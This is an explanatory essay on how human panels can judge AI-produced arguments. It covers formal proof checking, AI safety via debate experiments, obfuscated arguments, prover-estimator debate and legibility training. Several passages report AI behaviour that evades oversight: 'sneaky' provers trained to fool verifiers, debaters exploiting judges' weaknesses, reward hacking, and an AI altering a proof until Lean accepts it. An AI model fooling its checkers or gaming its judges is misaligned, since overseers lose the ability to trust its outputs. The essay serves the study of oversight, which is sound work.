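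The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
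- Several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of these come with their own formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest check took under four minutes on 64 processor threads and used about 50 gigabytes of memory.

None of this required anyone to follow the argument. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported on November 22 that nobody had understood the proof yet. In their statement, the communities say they are fully confident that it is correct and look forward to work explaining its new ideas.

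People can also check a proof by hand without understanding it. Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a new graduate student he spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser then asked him for the intuition behind the proof, and he had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

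Understanding shows why a result is true and where else the same idea might work, which a check doesn't do. Tao rebuilt the Jacobian counterexample from simpler pieces to gain this understanding, but he still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain in *Jacobian Conjecture* which terms appear in the map, but not why they have the coefficients they do. Bloom says the unit distance disproof taught mathematicians something about the problem, because it showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected, but he adds that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

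Suppose a careful recalculation confirms that recent trials found no benefit from screening. The recalculation would be correct whatever the reason for that result, but the screening panel needs to know the reason to judge whether to close the programme. If treatment now works well even on cancers found late, the result probably applies wherever patients get that treatment. But if many women in the comparison groups had themselves screened privately, the result is much weaker evidence for closing the programme.

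The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the proof and been convinced by it. He has a point, since most people who accept the Riemann proof have neither run a checker nor read the formal statement. But they are relying on many people and programs that could each have found a fault, and they don't have to rely on Alpöge or Claude.

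### What a successful check can miss

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that differs from what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A short Lean version that refers to "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A specialist would notice this at once, but other statements are much harder to read. The formal statement of the theorem that classifies finite simple groups, which are a kind of algebraic object, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

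The formal statement may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard estimates that the code does not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw the paper and the code together might easily assume it did.

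Even a machine-checked proof of the right theorem does not show that the written explanation is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the English one. An AI translating an argument into Lean can change it until the code compiles. Lean then confirms the theorem, but the English proof could still contain a mistake.

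Readers can also overestimate what a correct result implies. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. Fortnow adds that many other results assumed ETH, and that its failure removes this support for their conclusions but does not make them false.

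An argument can fail because of one unchecked step, even if all the others are correct. In the physics tests, an agent running the model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. For one problem, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used starting data from a published paper, although the question specified different data. If a panel confirms nine of an argument's ten necessary steps and gives the other a 50% chance of being true, the argument has at most a 50% chance of being sound, though a reader could easily think of it as 90% verified.

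### The three claims in the screening report

Most of these checks work for the claim that the programme does not lower deaths. In a few hours, a panel member can look up the trials the AI cites and confirm their designs, death counts and length of follow-up. If the AI supplies its calculation, the statistician can rerun it in minutes. A separate team that has not seen the AI's result could extract the data again, which might take weeks but would catch a misread table or a trial the AI counted twice.

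The panel should first settle which deaths the claim refers to. It would also need to do its own search for trials the AI left out, which takes more work than checking the AI's references.

The argument for counting only newer trials is harder to test because it depends on weighing considerations, but the panel can check part of it by recalculating the result with different cut-off years. Suppose the benefit disappears when the AI counts only trials that began after 1995. If it also disappears with every other cut-off between 1985 and 2000, the choice of year hardly matters. If it comes back at 1994 and 1996, the conclusion depends on a choice that the AI would have to justify.

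The panel can also test the AI's reason for the cut-off. If better treatment has made screening less useful, the benefit of screening should generally be smaller in trials where patients had better treatment. The pattern may be too faint to see with only a dozen trials, and the trials differ in other ways. But the test would at least give the panel evidence about the reason itself, which the references in the five pages may not provide.

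For the value claim, the panel can check the arithmetic but not the weight the AI gives to false alarms. Suppose the AI argues that a programme should end if it causes more than 100 false alarms for each death it prevents, and that this one causes 200. The panel can recalculate the 200, and a machine could prove that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the limit of 100 is a judgment call, and the trials could not show that it should be 100 rather than 300.

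## Setting a second argument against the first

The panel can easily recalculate a death rate it doubts, but it is harder to know which of perhaps two hundred claims in the five pages to doubt, especially in one afternoon. A second AI that knows as much as the first could look for the doubtful claims. If it objects that one trial on page three counted deaths from all causes, and the first AI denies this, the panel only has to check that trial's paper to see which AI is right.

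An explanation that still persuades the reader after an opponent has argued against it is better evidence than one nobody has challenged, because the opponent may expose a flaw the reader would have missed. This works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the reader can recognise it when the opponent points it out.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game for training AI systems:

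1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to win.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about Hawaii or the quality of the beaches. The debate follows a single line of argument, but if both players are good enough, its outcome is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

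Suppose the AI says that 312 of 1,024 death records name breast cancer as the cause, and the opponent knows that this is wrong. The opponent asks for separate totals for the first 512 records and the last 512. If the two add up to 312, at least one must be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong one and asks the AI to split that half again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single record, so the panel has to read only that one instead of all 1,024. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect players, a judge who can make only quick checks could in theory settle much harder problems by debate than by checking one AI's answers (in complexity theory, PSPACE instead of NP).

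The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" tested an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two programs arguing for different digits took turns choosing them. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not give a false value for a pixel.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test by experiment, because whether it holds depends on the subject and the judge.

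### One adviser or two

The first experiments with people were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The judges were 194 online workers with 90 seconds to look at the story. Short extracts chosen by the writers made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

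The arguments may have failed because neither side replied to the other. The team therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with extracts alone and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments.

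Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made two changes. Their judges could not see the story at all, only the arguments and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. They also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy, who hears only one side's explanation.

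Most of the experts in that study were university debaters, though some sessions used GPT-4 instead. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with only AI experts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, the system generated 16 drafts and used the most persuasive one.

| Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
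|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 54% | 76% |

The stories were fiction, and in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge began within five points of 50%, so prior knowledge hardly inflates these figures, though it did inflate those from the quiz with Claude. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If consultants argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions, an overall accuracy of 74% means that they succeeded about 88% of the time when arguing for the right one, a likelihood ratio of 2.2 (88/40). If debate judges were equally good at spotting the right answer whoever defended it, the ratio for debate was 84/16, or about 5. A panel that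 started at 20% would end at 35% after a convincing consultancy and at 57% after the AI won a debate.

GPT-4 was a more informative consultant than the students because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges still reached the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Judges lose this protection as consultants get better at arguing. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. Choosing the best of many drafts helps both sides in a debate, but in consultancy nobody uses it to expose a false claim.

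The judges' mistakes fit this account. In 52% of the wrong judgments after human consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. In debates, the most common problem (46%) was that the debater with the right answer overlooked good evidence, a mistake better debaters would make less often. A quarter of the wrong judgments in debates came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

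Much of the benefit may come from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also tested "double consultancy", in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. On easy questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so the replies mattered more there. The two-sided explanation that one model wrote for exam problems also brought a modest gain. A ministry short of time could get part of the benefit by asking for two reports that argue for opposite answers.

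### When the judge can see everything

In those experiments the debaters had read something that the judge could not, whereas the screening panel can open any trial it likes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics or science questions, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

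Consultancy is also a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. They therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to the screening report, since nobody told that AI which side to take. The consultant chose correctly on 84% of the questions without a hidden text, but judges were equally convinced whether or not it had chosen correctly, so its persuasiveness was no evidence that it was right. Judges also did worse when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when it had been assigned one, probably because the questions a model gets wrong are harder.

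When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected somewhat more right answers but accepted far fewer wrong ones. That trade-off is good for the panel, which expects four out of five of the AI's contrary recommendations to be wrong, but it would be bad for someone using an AI that is nearly always right.

The opponent also has to know something useful. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that when both sides have the same information, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opposing AI that knows less about screening trials than the panel would mostly waste the panel's time.

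### Newer debaters and stubborn judges

Carro and colleagues ran the most recent test with people, using two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. By design, about half started with a false general belief about the topic, so this test is a better model of mistaken experts than the experiments with unfamiliar stories.

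Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The rise looks more impressive than the final figure because the debate group happened to start below 50% and would have improved by guessing at random the second time. The percentages imply that the group had 92 members, and a group that size would reach 57.6% or more by guessing about one time in eleven.

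In another group, 63.0% of members were right after reading debates but before discussing them. Across both groups the figure is 61.3%, which is probably better than chance but gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. That would take the panel from 20% to 28%. These debaters were much more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, but they were not quoting from a hidden text with a tool to verify their quotations. Khan and colleagues had warned that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story to support it. A debate about screening should therefore probably require both sides to cite passages that the panel can open.

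Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before a discussion of three to ten minutes and 62.2% after it. When the researchers instead combined individual answers into a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The panel could easily copy this by having members vote privately before they confer.

Replacing the panel with an AI judge would be risky. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

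None of the judges in these experiments was a specialist in the subject under debate. A specialist should be better at deciding a disputed step, since she knows what a randomised trial looks like, but she may also be harder to persuade. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could lose by relying on a premise that both AIs accept and the judge rejects. If both AIs accept that treatment has made the old trials obsolete, no step in their debate will test that premise, and a panel member who disagrees may ignore everything built on it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives some reason for hope, because debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy for all five types of judge, including simulated judges with opposing beliefs. This is limited evidence about specialists, though, because lay beliefs about a controversy are a poor proxy for views formed over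 twenty years of running trials.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In the death records example, the opponent always knew which half was wrong. Suppose it knows only that the total is wrong, perhaps because a national registry gives a different figure. It then has to guess which half to attack. After ten rounds of guessing, it will probably end up at a record that the AI has counted correctly.

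Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*. In 2020 they ran debates between people on physics questions, and found that the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048. A quick test proves that this 617-digit number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would need to know something about the factors to say which.

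A judge might notice that this argument looks odd, but the physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a claim that sounds relevant, would support the false answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true. She argues for it, then does the same for the claims that support it. After many repetitions, she has a long argument that probably contains a false step, and she doesn't know where it is either.

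An honest expert's argument can look much like a dishonest one, because it may also be long and depend on every step. In both cases, one side says that the chance of a serious error is small and the other says it is too large. If an argument has 200 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random will find the error only 5% of the time. A panel faces the same difficulty when it checks ten references in a report, finds them all correct, and hears an opponent say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

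The problem can also work against the experts. Barnes and Christiano note that specialists are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence comes partly from experience. If the panel's best reason to distrust a trial is that its members have seen similar trials go wrong, an AI with a tidy written argument could persuade a minister over their objections and still be mistaken.

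*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the two argue about that smaller claim in the same way. If the prover can't show that any estimate is wrong, the estimator wins. Hiding a flaw from both sides no longer helps the prover, since the estimator can express a little doubt about every smaller claim.

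A 200-step argument shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. If every step must hold, the steps are independent and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has an 82% chance of being sound. At 99% per step, the chance is only 13%. Hardly anyone could tell 99% from 99.9% for a claim about the quality of a trial, so the prover could not reliably win even if all 200 steps were true.

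The method therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if the prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion would change little if the probabilities of its parts changed slightly. "Most of these twelve trials found no benefit" is fairly stable because one misread trial would not overturn it, while a chain of inferences from one unusual subgroup is unstable. An AI that loses because it could not find a stable argument has failed to prove its claim, but the claim may still be true.

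The protection against a dishonest prover does not depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can win on average with computing effort comparable to the prover's. The proof assumes that a claim can be broken down until a person can judge the smallest parts, and it treats those human judgments as the standard of truth. The original version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The theorem applies to systems trained to play this game, so a ministry could not get the same guarantee by telling two chatbots to act as prover and estimator.

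### Training a model to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the first AI to write arguments whose flaws are easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model by rewarding it for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

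The benefit carried over to people working under a time limit, who judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on. A model rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems but wrote solutions that people found hard to evaluate. Training for checkability gave up some of that accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax, although later rounds recovered part of it. The loss might be worth accepting on a screening report, since being able to see the AI's errors may improve the panel's decisions more than a slightly more capable AI would.

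The sneaky solutions improved too, and people became worse at catching them. So the training that made the model better at helping readers also made it better at fooling them when it played the other role. Kirchner and colleagues could reward the right role only because they had an answer key, which the screening panel lacks. A solution can also be easy to follow without showing how the model reached its answer.

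Training by debate requires a judge but no answer key, which can make the judge the weak point. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that debate can reduce reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. Carro and colleagues also cite work on mathematics in which training by debate raised accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

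### When neither side has made a mistake

Suppose both AIs now agree that screening 10,000 people prevents five deaths and causes 1,000 false alarms, but one still recommends ending the programme and the other recommends keeping it. Neither has said anything false that the other could refute, so the theory of debate gives no reason to expect the better recommendation to win. The verdict depends on how much the judge minds false alarms, and perhaps on which AI wrote better.

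Reaching this point is still useful because if an opponent with every reason to attack the figures accepts them, the panel can stop arguing about trials and discuss how many false alarms a prevented death is worth. The opponent can also supply the description that the first AI left out. "A thousand people frightened for nothing" and "nine in ten people have no false alarm" both describe the same result fairly, and readers who have seen both are less likely to be swayed by the wording of either.

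A debate can also test whether the judge's values are consistent. An AI might point out that the panel's guideline for another cancer accepts 300 false alarms per death prevented, so a limit of 100 here needs a reason. There may be one, such as a more painful follow-up test. If there isn't, some members may change their limit because of a fact about their own past decisions. But the inconsistency alone doesn't show which of the two guidelines they should change.

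Irving and colleagues allow a debater to win by showing that a question has no confident answer. In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. In the screening debate, an AI could try to show that the choice depends on a limit between 50 and 200, and that competent people can defend either end. This would probably be the most honest result, but a judge who must pick one of two recommendations can't reward it, so the ministry would have to allow a verdict of "no confident answer" in advance.

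Michael and colleagues add that when the right answer depends on the judge's goals and values, debaters may need to ask about these before committing to one. They also warn that a debater could persuade a judge to frame the question in a way that goes against the judge's own interests. Panel members could protect themselves a little by writing down their limits before the debate and explaining any change afterwards.

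Who judges the debate then matters more than who argues it. Twelve cancer specialists and twelve people who have been through a false alarm could hear the same faultless debate, understand it fully, and reach opposite verdicts. If the ministry wants the decision to reflect the priorities of the people it invites for screening, some of those people should judge this part of the debate.

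## What experts can go by besides the argument

People who have been through a false alarm can say how much it mattered to them, but few of them could tell whether an AI has read a trial correctly. They would have to decide whom to believe on other grounds. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can rationally choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

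- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- credentials and other experts' ratings of the two
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's record of being right

An argument can justify a listener's belief in its conclusion directly or indirectly. In direct justification, she has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she can't judge the premises, but infers from how an expert argues that he knows more than his rival. If he answers every objection and his rival answers none, that is some evidence that he is better informed. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

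Indirect justification is much weaker when the speaker is a language model. A model can answer every objection within seconds whichever side it is defending, and companies train models partly on whether people approve of their answers. Direct justification doesn't depend on who is speaking, but the reader has to be able to check the steps.

Goldman notes that scientists can assess a colleague by comparing his claims with what they already believe. The screening panel's members are experts, so they can judge the AI this way on everything outside the disagreement. The method works badly on the disputed point, because the question there is whether the panel's beliefs are wrong.

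Credentials are less informative for an AI than for a doctor. GPT-4 came close to expert level on the American medical licensing exam. But a doctor who passes has usually also spent years with patients and tends to have other abilities that a model can pass without.

Interests are harder to identify. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI earns no fee and files no declaration of interests, so the panel would have to test for bias by changing the request, for instance by removing the remark about savings.

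### Learning whom to trust

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether people use track records. In four experiments, Jones, Wong and colleagues gave people 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The participants then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

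The adviser was usually an AI (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) with instructions to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four questions it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The percentages show how many people then adopted its answer:

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback on earlier answers | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
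|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the person had got right and felt sure of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the person had got right and felt sure of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One the person felt sure of, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People learned to tell good advisers from bad ones only when they found out the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people about as often as one that had been right four times (the gap between 48% and 38% could be chance). Even with feedback, 61% of people who were unsure followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times.

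In the fourth experiment, people trusted GPT-5 from the start. On the first question, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while other participants acting as advisers persuaded 50%. After that, GPT-5 was far more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but the record made no clear difference for the human advisers.

The third experiment also shows that a good record can mislead. The adviser was always wrong on the fifth question, so the 67% gave up a correct answer because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. On average, they had been about 95% sure of that answer.

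Switching was more reasonable than it sounds. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. Someone who starts out thinking every level of accuracy is equally likely, and then sees the adviser get four out of four questions right, should expect the adviser to be right 83% of the time, compared with 55% for people's own confident answers.

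Without feedback, people sometimes resisted false claims on questions they felt sure about. In the second experiment, they sided with the always-wrong adviser in 53% of the early disagreements and with the always-right one in 83%. But this resistance did not carry over to the fifth question. Similarly, a panel member who catches the AI misdescribing a trial might correct that sentence and still trust the rest.

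Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start but were no harder to persuade. Most participants were students, nobody earned money for being right, and the AI was allowed to lie, so specialists reading an honest report might do better. Real expertise seems to help somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and on those accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

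### From settled questions to open ones

Goldman argues that a layperson who can't judge an expert's present claims may still be able to judge his past ones, because claims can become easier to judge with time. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't.

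The screening panel could build a track record for the AI in the same way. It would need to use finished trials whose results haven't been published, because the AI has probably read the results of older ones. The AI and the panel members could each predict the unpublished results.

The panel should then count its disagreements with the AI separately. Suppose the AI answers 100 questions. It agrees with the panel on 92 of them, and both are right. They disagree on the other eight, and the AI is right on three of those. The AI is then 95% accurate overall but right in only 38% of the disagreements, and the panel needs the second figure when the AI contradicts it.

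A record like this would be good evidence of whether the AI reads trials accurately. It would be weaker evidence of whether the older trials should count, and no evidence of how many false alarms a prevented death is worth. Developers can train a model on questions with known answers, so it may be better at those than at other questions. Some evidence suggests that skill transfers poorly. Models that lead general tests of AI agents did little better than chance at picking the safety proposals that researchers preferred. In physics, agents that were excellent at calculation were much worse at choosing what to calculate.

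### When several models agree

The ministry might ask several AI systems and count the votes. Goldman shows when this helps. Suppose that X believes a claim and Y agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false)

A guru's disciples agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so the agreement of a thousand disciples is no further evidence that he is right. Agreement between two experts who never speak to each other can also be weaker evidence if they learned from the same teacher, because they may have picked up the same mistakes.

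Models from different companies have this problem too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

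n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

These three models count as about 1.4 independent judges. In one comparison, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

These figures can be put into Goldman's condition. If two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, the second agrees with the first about 96% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is about 1.6, compared with 11.5 if their errors were independent. A panel that gives the first model a 20% chance of being right should raise that to 29% when the second agrees. If the panel assumed the errors were independent, it would raise it to 74%.

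Consulting more models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of those models chose the same wrong option. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

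*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that voting among models can still help to the extent that they make different mistakes, although no vote can reveal a mistake they all share. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

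### The same answer to a reworded question

An easier check is to ask one model the same question in several ways. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way on financial exam questions. They varied the questions in ten ways, such as paraphrasing them, translating them and reordering the options. The models' answers stayed highly consistent in 92.5% of the cases where the original answer was right and in 60% of those where it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

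Inconsistency was a much stronger sign of error. It occurred in 39.8% of the cases with a wrong answer and only 7.5% of those with a right one. If these rates applied to the screening report, the panel's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is right would rise from 20% to 28% if the recommendation stayed the same after rewording, and fall below 5% if it changed.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) seems more encouraging about consistency. Among larger models, those that answered paraphrased questions more consistently were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79, though among small models the relationship was reversed. But this compares whole models, and a panel that has already chosen a good model still has to judge one answer. Good models are often consistent when they are wrong.

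### Writing down an opinion first

Panel members could record their own conclusions before they read the AI's, which probably reduces the AI's influence on them. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews swayed people most when they read the summary first, and much less when they had already read the reviews.

Evidence is mixed on whether answering before seeing the AI's answer improves accuracy. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people worked on brain teasers. Those who had to attempt an answer before using ChatGPT did better than those who could use it from the start and those who had no help. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final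 diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first did significantly better. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors had little to gain by resisting it.

In the trial, some doctors answered first and then pasted their answers into the AI. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them, but its answers fully overlapped with theirs in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. If the panel includes its own conclusions in the request, the AI may agree largely because it has seen them.

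Recording an opinion is also not enough by itself. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments had done so, and in the third experiment the AI still talked 44% of those without feedback out of a correct answer. Recording one's confidence as well may be more useful. The pooled results imply that at 50% confidence, the AI persuaded people about equally often whether they had been wrong (83%) or right (82%). At 90% confidence, the figures were 77% and 60%. A member who abandons a firmly held view therefore has slightly better evidence that the AI is right than one who was unsure, because at 90% confidence the AI persuaded people about 1.3 times as often when they had been wrong as when they had been right.

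### Refusing to act on a convincing argument

If a convincing argument is such weak evidence, perhaps people should sometimes decline to act on one even when they can't answer it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend had complained that few people know how to accept a conclusion once they have heard a valid argument for it. Alexander at first agreed, but then decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea. He thought he could probably out-argue most uneducated people on almost anything, so if they had the skill, they would believe whatever he wanted.

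Scott Alexander's essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" describes how Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox books on ancient history completely convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. False arguments in this field evidently persuaded him as easily as true ones, so he stopped treating persuasiveness as evidence there and kept to the mainstream view. He still trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects.

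The policy suits a health minister, who can defer to specialists, better than it suits the panel. The specialists on the panel have no one else to defer to, because their own view is the mainstream one. If they treat it as the safe default, they will protect their mistakes along with everything they have got right.

The policy would also reject true discoveries. A mathematician who followed it strictly could have ignored the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, on the grounds that most clever arguments against a widely held belief are wrong. But an argument can justify an investigation without justifying belief. The mathematicians who had expected the conjecture to be true checked the disproof instead of dismissing it or taking it on trust.

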